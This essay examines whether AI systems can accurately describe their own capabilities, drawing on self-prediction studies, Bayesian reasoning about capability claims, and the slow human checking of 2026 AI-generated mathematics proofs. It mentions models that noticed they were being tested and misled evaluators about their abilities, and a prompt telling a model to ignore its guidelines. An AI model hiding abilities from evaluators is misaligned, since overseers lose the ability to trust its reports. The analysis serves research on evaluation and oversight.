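A model learns much of what it can say about AI from text that people wrote before it existed. Bai and colleagues found signs of this when they asked models to identify who had written a passage. GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as the author because it "isn't released yet". The Chinese model GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time when asked who it was. The models also tended to credit good writing to the GPT and Claude families, whoever had written it.

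A model that bases its self-description on text about weaker predecessors will probably understate its ability. Models trained from now on may also learn from news stories that announce the AGI era, and could repeat that claim without being any more capable. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) points out that training text contains both technical criticism of language models and promotional claims about them, and that the style of the prompt affects which a model reproduces.

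Developers then train the model to speak as an assistant. Šekrst counted stock phrases in the published training data of small open models. "As an AI language model" never occurred in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older collection of general text. It occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection, and about 2,664 times per billion in a set of example conversations for training assistants. "I don't have access", a statement about ability, occurred about 100 times per billion tokens in Dolma and 729 times per billion in the example conversations.

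The statement "I don't have access to the internet" may have been true of the assistant in a training example, but a model that learns to repeat it could still say it after someone gives it a browser. Training can also encourage false claims. In one common method, people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If one answer claims a skill, people can't tell whether the claim is true from reading the answers alone, because they would have to test the skill.

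*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on hundreds of traits. Nearly all placed themselves towards the knowledgeable and competent ends of the scales. Some of these ratings may be fair, but they can't help anyone pick out the capable models when almost every model rates itself highly.

Changing the prompt can reverse how a model describes itself. When Šekrst asked a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. Even when asked for one word with no hedging, it said yes nine times. When Šekrst removed the hidden formatting that marks an assistant's turn in a conversation, the share of replies in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

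Larger assistants have had much more training and may be steadier than this small model. But prompts can affect claims about ability as well as consciousness. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) examines cases where models claim capabilities they lack, and treats these claims as a response to the conversation.

### Models that deny having preferences or experiences

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models to measure how often models deny having preferences or experiences. Each model had to choose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, write the piece, and then describe what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the conversations and experiences in 18.0%. Those that denied having preferences were about four to six times as likely to deny having experiences.

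Some models' answers depended heavily on the form of the question. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of its conversations, but in the final survey it denied having experiences in 85% of them.

DeTure argues that if developers train a model to misreport its inner states, nobody can trust its reports about its capabilities either. This worry has some basis, because other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave elsewhere. But DeTure's conversations included no questions about ability, so they don't test whether models that deny having experiences also misreport their capabilities. The argument also assumes that the denials are false, which the survey can't establish. Šekrst concludes more cautiously that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to have it.

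### Self-predictions compared with behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can describe their own behaviour. They ran nine models from six laboratories, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine tests covering honesty, bias, knowledge, tool misuse and other topics.

In one test, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gave in when a user insisted that its correct exam answer was wrong. They asked the model to predict this rate for each subject and scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject. A constant prediction counts as zero because it doesn't show on which subjects the model is more likely to give in.

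The table gives average correlations across the tests, with a comparison that uses the same information.

| Information available | Model predicting its own behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, from an outside analyst |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, when asked about AI agents in general |

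More information helped, but even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Asking the model about itself instead of about AI agents in general gave no advantage. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did.

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same record of results as the model and may simply have been a better forecaster than some of the smaller models. But the models were also no better at predicting their own behaviour from their own records than at predicting another model's behaviour from its records. The useful information was in the records, which anyone could read, so these results give no sign of privileged access.

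One of the nine tests measured ability directly, as accuracy in different exam subjects. The models' predictions from a description had a correlation of only 0.06 with their accuracy, while the average accuracy of the other models had a correlation of 0.83. There was not much for a model to know about itself here, because the same subjects tended to be hard for all of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that was specific to a model as:

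1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation with the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If c were 0.85, for example, a correlation of 0.83 would leave about 5% specific to the model. The estimate for this test was about 4%. The low score of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence about private self-knowledge. It is stronger evidence that the models failed to use public knowledge, since a model that knew only which subjects are hard for AI could have predicted its own results well.

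Correlation shows whether a model can predict its relative strengths and weaknesses, but a claim of general capability also depends on its overall level of ability. The models' predictions were biased in their own favour. On tests of harmful behaviour, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the ability test, where a high score is desirable, they predicted higher scores for themselves. This bias could lead a system to claim general capability too early.

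The more advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves. The difference was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. Stronger models have since come out.

A different method gave a similar result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 questionnaire items about habits such as agreeing too readily or refusing too often. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour, while human and AI raters agreed with each other at 0.51. The models described only one trait, verbosity, fairly well.

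### Training models to describe themselves accurately

Developers can reward a model for describing itself accurately rather than just plausibly. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tried this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, using nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. One asks how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, and another whether a change to the prompt would change its answer.

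Even strong models make simple mistakes when asked about their own capability. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623. Researchers then added a misleading sentence to the problem, and GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both models had predicted that the sentence would make no difference.

Zeng and colleagues measure skill as a model's score minus the score of a simple rule based only on the model's average behaviour. If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, a rule that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. A model whose predictions are right 96% of the time would then have a skill of 0.01.

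Researchers trained three open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, by rewarding predictions that matched the model's measured behaviour. Training on a mix of question types made all three better at these predictions on average, including on problem sets kept out of training. Training on one type of question often helped with others, but the gains were uneven, and Qwen3-8B got worse when it was trained only on predictions about long conversations.

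The gains are not good evidence of introspection. Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could. Another pair of models showed some advantage for self-prediction, but the pattern was inconsistent. A system's claim about its own ability can be well founded without introspection. However, the benchmark consists of short, controlled tasks, so it can't show that a trained model would correctly judge its ability across whole professions.

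Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system, a task closer to recognising their own capability. They measured each model's actual ability with five attempts per question. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised Qwen3-4B's score on maths from 0.51 to 0.80. The score weights both kinds of decision equally, so a model that could solve 82% of the questions would score only about 0.45 by attempting all of them.

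This training left the models about as good at solving problems as before. A simpler method, which trained them to copy the correct decision for each question, left them with an average of only about 34% of their maths performance and 20% of their science performance. As Qwen3-4B lost its ability in science, its decisions increasingly matched what it had been able to do before the training, so its self-description was out of date.

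Yang and colleagues could see this because they retested every model after training. Blandfort and Pawar found a milder form of the problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved. A model could also understate its ability if later training made it more capable but it kept describing its old limits.

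Models can apparently be trained to describe themselves accurately, at least for small models and narrow questions, but their self-descriptions need checking after every change to the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also recommends more rigorous checks of models' self-descriptions when the stakes are high.

### How much a claim should change the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a system is generally capable after it has claimed to be:

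P(capable | claim) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the chance, before anyone hears the claim, that the system has general capability; t is the chance that a system with general capability would make the claim; and f, the false-claim rate, is the chance that a system without general capability would make it.

Suppose 5% of systems are generally capable and 80% of those say they are. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are capable and 40 of those say so. If 30% of the other 950 also claim to be capable, that adds 285 false claims. Only 40 of the 325 claims are then true, so a claim raises the chance that a system is capable from 5% to about 12%. If only 2% of the other 950 make the claim, there are 19 false claims. Then 40 of the 59 claims are true, and a claim raises the chance to about 68%.

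Asking the same system again adds less evidence than it seems to, because all its answers come from the same training. Whatever made the first answer false would probably make the others false too. If the answers were independent, three yeses would raise the chance that the claim is true from 5% to about 50%, even with a false-claim rate of 30%. Asking different models does not make the answers fully independent, because the models learn from much of the same text. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, self-predictions were consistent when repeated and similar across models, but inaccurate.

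Researchers could estimate the false-claim rate by questioning systems that they know are not generally capable. They would have to try many prompts, because Šekrst's small model claimed to be conscious in 8% of its answers to a plain question and 76% when told to ignore its guidelines. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, they would also need about 149 independent systems, none of which made a false claim. DeTure's 115 models are too few, and they are not independent because many belong to the same families.

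The 80% figure is even harder to check. There is no agreed set of generally capable systems, so nobody can measure how often such systems produce statements that they are generally capable. A developer that trained its models to avoid the subject could make the true figure very low.

### When a capable system says nothing

The same formula applies when a system does not make the claim, with the chance that each kind of system would not make it. The table again starts from a 5% chance that the system is generally capable.

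| Capable systems that claim it | Other systems that claim it | Chance after a claim | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 2% | 68% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 2% | 12% | 4.9% |

If capable systems usually say that they are capable, silence is fairly good evidence that a system is not. If training has made them reluctant to say so, as in the bottom row, silence is almost no evidence either way. A claim is also weaker evidence in that row than in the one above, although the false-claim rate is the same.

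Even without trained reluctance, a system that recognised its general capability might have a reason to hide it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that a few studies have found models that noticed they were being tested and misled evaluators about what they could do. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and it is uncertain how far it applies to ordinary use.

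A system's behaviour could show that it has recognised an ability it hasn't reported. For example, if it stopped passing legal work to a specialist model and its results remained good, that would be some evidence that it had recognised a new ability. But a new instruction or a change in training could have the same effect, and a system that was deliberately hiding the ability might keep passing the work on.

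### Forecasts that outsiders can check

A general claim such as "I can do most intellectual work" is hard to test. A system would give more informative evidence if it predicted, before a round of tests, which of two hundred kinds of work it would do at a professional level. Someone outside the company would store the predictions so that nobody could change them. Outside evaluators would then choose the tasks and grade the results without seeing the predictions.

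The evaluators should also record a forecast made without the system's input, such as one based on how other models have performed. Suppose the two forecasts agree on 170 kinds of work and disagree on 30. Only those 30 can show whether the system had information that the outside forecast missed. If the system is right about 24 of them, guessing is an unlikely explanation, because it would get at least 24 right only about once in 1,400 tries. If the system is right about 15, its forecasts have added nothing, even if it was right about all the other 170.

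Once evaluators have marked all two hundred kinds of work, they no longer need the system's opinion of them, but its record of accuracy can help them choose what to test next. If the system has usually been right when it disagreed with the outside forecast, its statement that it can do an untested kind of work that other models fail at is a good reason to test that work.

After a change to the model or its harness, evaluators would have to check at least some of the forecasts again. Records from earlier versions can still help them estimate the false-claim rate. Suppose five earlier versions each correctly said that they were not generally capable, and the sixth says that it is. The five denials support the sixth version's claim, but only weakly. Even if the versions were independent, there would be a one in twenty chance of five correct denials in a row with a false-claim rate as high as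 45%.

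## How far human verification lags behind capability

Outsiders can confirm a system's forecasts about itself only by testing its work, which takes time. The verification lag is the time people need to elicit the ability, build a test that is hard enough, run it, check the output, and agree on what it shows. These steps can overlap, and one may take hours while another takes months. Some of the best-documented examples come from mathematics in 2026, when AI models began to settle questions that had been open for decades.

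### Eliciting the ability

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n increases. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

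The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company privately asked Sawin and several other mathematicians to verify the proof.

Another mathematician, Xiao Ma, then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. If the public model could do this all along, its ability had gone unnoticed since its release. But the model had hints. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, reports, citing the transcript, that the model learned from the prompt that a disproof existed, was asked for a few profound ideas, and was then asked to expand on one of them.

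The newsletter calls these hints minimal and easy to automate, but the first may have helped more than that suggests. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős was right, so without the hint a model might have put its effort into proving the conjecture, or given up on a disproof too early. Whoever picked the idea to expand on may also have used expert judgement. The reproduction is good evidence that the public model could build the argument with help, but weaker evidence that it could have settled the question while it was still open. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. As The Intrinsic Perspective points out, nobody knows which earlier versions could have done the same, so the length of the lag is unknown.

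A case from 10 July is clearer because the problem was still open and the model was public. Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. The prompt included an instruction to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up, and the model produced a proof in one hour. Nobody has reported whether it would have succeeded without that instruction.

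A system usually shares this part of the lag with its developer. If nobody had prompted GPT-5.5 to try to disprove Erdős's conjecture, it could not have learned from its own results that it was able to. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a system might discover its abilities sooner if it experimented with its own prompts and harness.

### Building a test that is hard enough

METR, a research organisation that evaluates leading AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published in May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June it obtained three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider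 them robust.

A simple curve shows why estimates become unstable near the top of a test:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β = 1 and the five longest tasks in a test each take people 16 hours. Based on those five tasks alone, a model that passes three has an estimated horizon of 24 hours, and one that passes four has an estimated horizon of 64 hours. If a model passes all five, the estimate has no upper limit. A different value of β would change the 24-hour and 64-hour estimates.

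Longer tasks would let tests measure higher levels of capability, but they take longer to prepare. To establish that a job takes a skilled person a month, someone has to spend about a month on it, and hiring more people doesn't shorten that. The AI system can't skip this step either, because it can't tell how long a person would take from how long it takes itself.

Unsolved problems avoid the ceiling. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a fixed collection of open mathematical problems, which mathematicians helped to sort by importance. The collection is partly meant to provide a "denominator", so that people can see how many problems of a given importance AI has and hasn't solved. Company announcements often leave out the denominator. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results on 1 August, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't mentioned how many other problems it had spent money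 on without solving them.

A test made of open problems is easier to build but harder to mark, because nobody has a solution to compare the answers with. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct "without expert review".

### Running the test

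The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in finite time. That can't happen in a real fluid, so it would mean the equations break down.

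OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August and that its benchmark results were unusually strong. On 1 September, the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and it set agents to work on all the open ones. Some agents tried to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions, and others tried to disprove it.

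OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including the same question for a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force, which the Euler equations describe. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

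The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using AI tools on related problems. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about their approach than the company admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped train its models. If the agents benefited from such data, the result is weaker evidence of what they could do alone.

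Four days is a short time for a test this difficult, but few outside evaluators could pay to run it. They also had no access to the model, which was still unreleased at the end of November. They could study its proofs but couldn't test it on new problems of their choosing.

### What Lean certifies

Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI used, is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the code compiles with no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem follows from the definitions, as both are written in the code. A person doesn't need to understand the proof to be confident of that.

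People still have to check that the definitions mean what mathematicians normally mean by the same words, because otherwise the code could prove a theorem about the wrong thing. They also have to judge whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether an accompanying paper is right, since Lean can't check any of these.

GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, with the code and a 166-page paper. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and a mathematician told NPR that there seemed to be a consensus that it was correct. But several mathematicians found the paper almost unreadable, so they trusted the theorem without learning much about why it was true.

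The theorem is also narrower than the headlines suggested. It covers only a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth force. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, but *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that the question for a fluid with no outside force is still open.

### A paper and its code that do not match

About a month after the announcement, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. They explain how this can happen with a school-level example. The task is to show that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave Astra this faulty proof to translate into Lean:

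p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0

The factorisation is wrong, because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is clearly nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Astra found it and wrote a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues trace this to the way AI systems usually produce such code. The system drafts a formal proof using the written proof as a guide, runs the checker, and revises the draft until the checker accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success, so if the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to replace the faulty part to succeed.

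The paper and the Lean code differ in both steps of the Navier–Stokes proof that were examined in detail. In one, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function (successive rates of change), but the Lean code needs five, so the Lean result is weaker than the paper's claim. In the other, the paper and the code use different methods and reach different bounds on a term involving the fluid's pressure.

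They do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore casts little doubt on the theorem, but it means people still have to check the paper in the ordinary way.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that always works. People can still check a particular translation. These researchers did so, and they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

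### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. One claims a faster way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, where the number of steps grows roughly as n^2.25 instead of about n^2.37. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant. According to the blogger Zvi, most attempts used a single prompt, which told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was unsolved.

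The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Zvi notes that these manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

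Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI had published a false argument that the model presented as a solution.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Human checking was slow even where experts were willing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

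We can't tell from these figures how well the model knew which problems it had solved. Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give its success rate, because a group can cover more than one problem and OpenAI chose which results to publish. To judge the model's self-knowledge, we would also need to know how often it claimed to have solved a problem when it hadn't. If it wrote a confident proof every time, then OpenAI or the Lean checker, rather than the model, identified the correct ones. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

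Some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the problems, because these were very specific or assumed the opposite of what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did, it was testing itself in part of the project, and its choices might show whether it could pick problems it was able to solve.

### Agreeing on what a result shows

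Experts can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about what it shows. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it claimed that the main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that within days, experts objected that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Combining recent ideas is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than OpenAI's claim suggested.

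A longer dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that such a theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of existence. According to its statement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics website, the written proof dates from 9 September and its models finished the Lean version on 16 October.

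OpenAI left the release to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept all the material private. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's main task was to check that the definitions and theorems in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they published about a million lines of Lean code but held back the 1,147-page written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand".

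After criticism of this secrecy, the committee released the written proof and the rest of the material on 25 November, marking each item as unassessed. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but that it was hard and slow to determine whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

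The argument continued after the tests were passed. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the Columbia website, argues that OpenAI was wrong to present its proof as part of a solution to the prize problem. The post cites the official problem description, which excludes a weak form of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. It argues that OpenAI's proof takes this weak form.

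The critic and the committee could both be right about the mathematics. The code may prove that a theory of the right kind exists but leave out properties the prize requires. The committee's verdict is good evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI described the result fairly.

The assessment was still unfinished at the end of November. The released manuscript also covers two more ambitious theories. OpenAI based its claim about a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics, on one of them. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from the same website, calls the committee's assessments of this material highly incomplete. It objects that the supposed completion lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

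### Who knew first

The dates show how far OpenAI was ahead of outsiders and put limits on how far a model could have been ahead of OpenAI.

| Result (all dates 2026) | Model has a proof | Lean version finished | OpenAI announces it | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | By 20 May | Not reported | 20 May | Mathematicians checked it before the announcement |
| Navier–Stokes | 5 September | 6 September | 8 September | Researchers reported the mismatch on 6 October |
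| 722 manuscripts | By 6 October | About 42% of main results by late November | 6 October | Still under way in late November |
| Yang–Mills | 9 September | 16 October | 26 October | Committee satisfied with the existence proof on 10 November |

In the Navier–Stokes case, the agents had a proof before any person had read it. Nobody has reported how confident the agents were in it, or whether they were more confident than in the failed attempts on other problems. Once Lean accepted the formal proof, the agents and OpenAI had the same strong evidence. If the agents knew first that they had succeeded, their lead over OpenAI was probably less than a day, compared with OpenAI's two-day lead over the public.

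The committee gave its verdict on the Yang–Mills proof 62 days after the proof was written. OpenAI had the proof throughout, so the delay gave the model no lead over its developer. The unit-distance result is less clear. The internal model produced the proof, OpenAI suspected that it was right, and outside mathematicians confirmed it. An outsider discovered what the public GPT-5.5 could do, and there is no sign that either the model or OpenAI had noticed.

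The withdrawn manuscripts show why producing an answer differs from knowing that it is right. They probably looked much like the model's other solutions when it wrote them. The model had also been told to present a full solution, so doing so is weak evidence that it judged the solution correct.

People also made the most important inferences about what the model could do. OpenAI's researchers saw strong benchmark results and set the agents to work on the prize problems. When the agents solved the Euler problem, the researchers inferred that Navier–Stokes was within reach and moved agents to it. A system that recognised its own ability could have made that inference itself and proposed the attempt, but OpenAI doesn't report that any agent did. Even if one had, it would have recognised only its mathematical ability, which is much narrower than general capability.

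### Whether the lag helps the system

If people need months to confirm that a system has an ability, the system has months in which it could recognise that ability first. It doesn't have to wait for a committee to publish a report or for experts to agree on whether a result deserves a prize, but it still has to attempt the task, know the human standard and find out whether its work meets it.

Slow checking is the largest problem, because it also delays the feedback that a system needs to judge itself. Suppose a system's success rate at legal work rises steadily over six months from 40% to 80%, the professional standard. If lawyers need two months to mark each piece of work, then on the day the system reaches 80%, its newest confirmed results show only about 67%. If it waits for the lawyers' marks, it will learn that it has reached 80% two months later, at the same time as they do. To know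 sooner, it has to rely on its own marks, which are often too lenient.

A system could overcome this if old feedback were still informative. Weather forecasters learn only afterwards whether they were right, yet their past results give them good reason to trust tomorrow's forecast. Similarly, a system could use the lawyers' marks on its earlier work to correct for its own leniency. It could then have good evidence, before any lawyer had marked the new work, that it had reached 80%.

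This works only if the system's errors stay much the same as it improves. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot, in which case its old correction would be too small. Developers also change their models quickly. OpenAI was still training its model during the Navier–Stokes effort and gave the agents a newer version partway through. Feedback that took two months to arrive would have applied to a model no longer in use.

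### How far computer checks can close the gap

The main reply to this objection is that computers can now do much of the checking. Cook writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) that producing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. For Navier–Stokes, an AI model did it in 17 hours. So in mathematics, a system can get feedback without waiting for a person to check its work.

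The speed varies a lot, however. The formal version of Yang–Mills came 37 days after the written proof, about 50 times as long as for Navier–Stokes, although OpenAI's models may not have worked on it continuously. Most of the main results in the October release still had no formal version weeks later. People also had to check whether the Yang–Mills code proved the right theorem, and a system that had accepted the first version would have overestimated what it had shown.

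A verified proof shows that a system solved one problem, but not how often it solves problems of that kind. A claim of general capability also has to cover work such as reviewing a lease, which still has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

Where computer checks work, they help the developer as much as the system. Faster and more reliable checks let a system judge its own mathematics better, but they may also shrink its lead over the developer to the time it takes someone to read the log.
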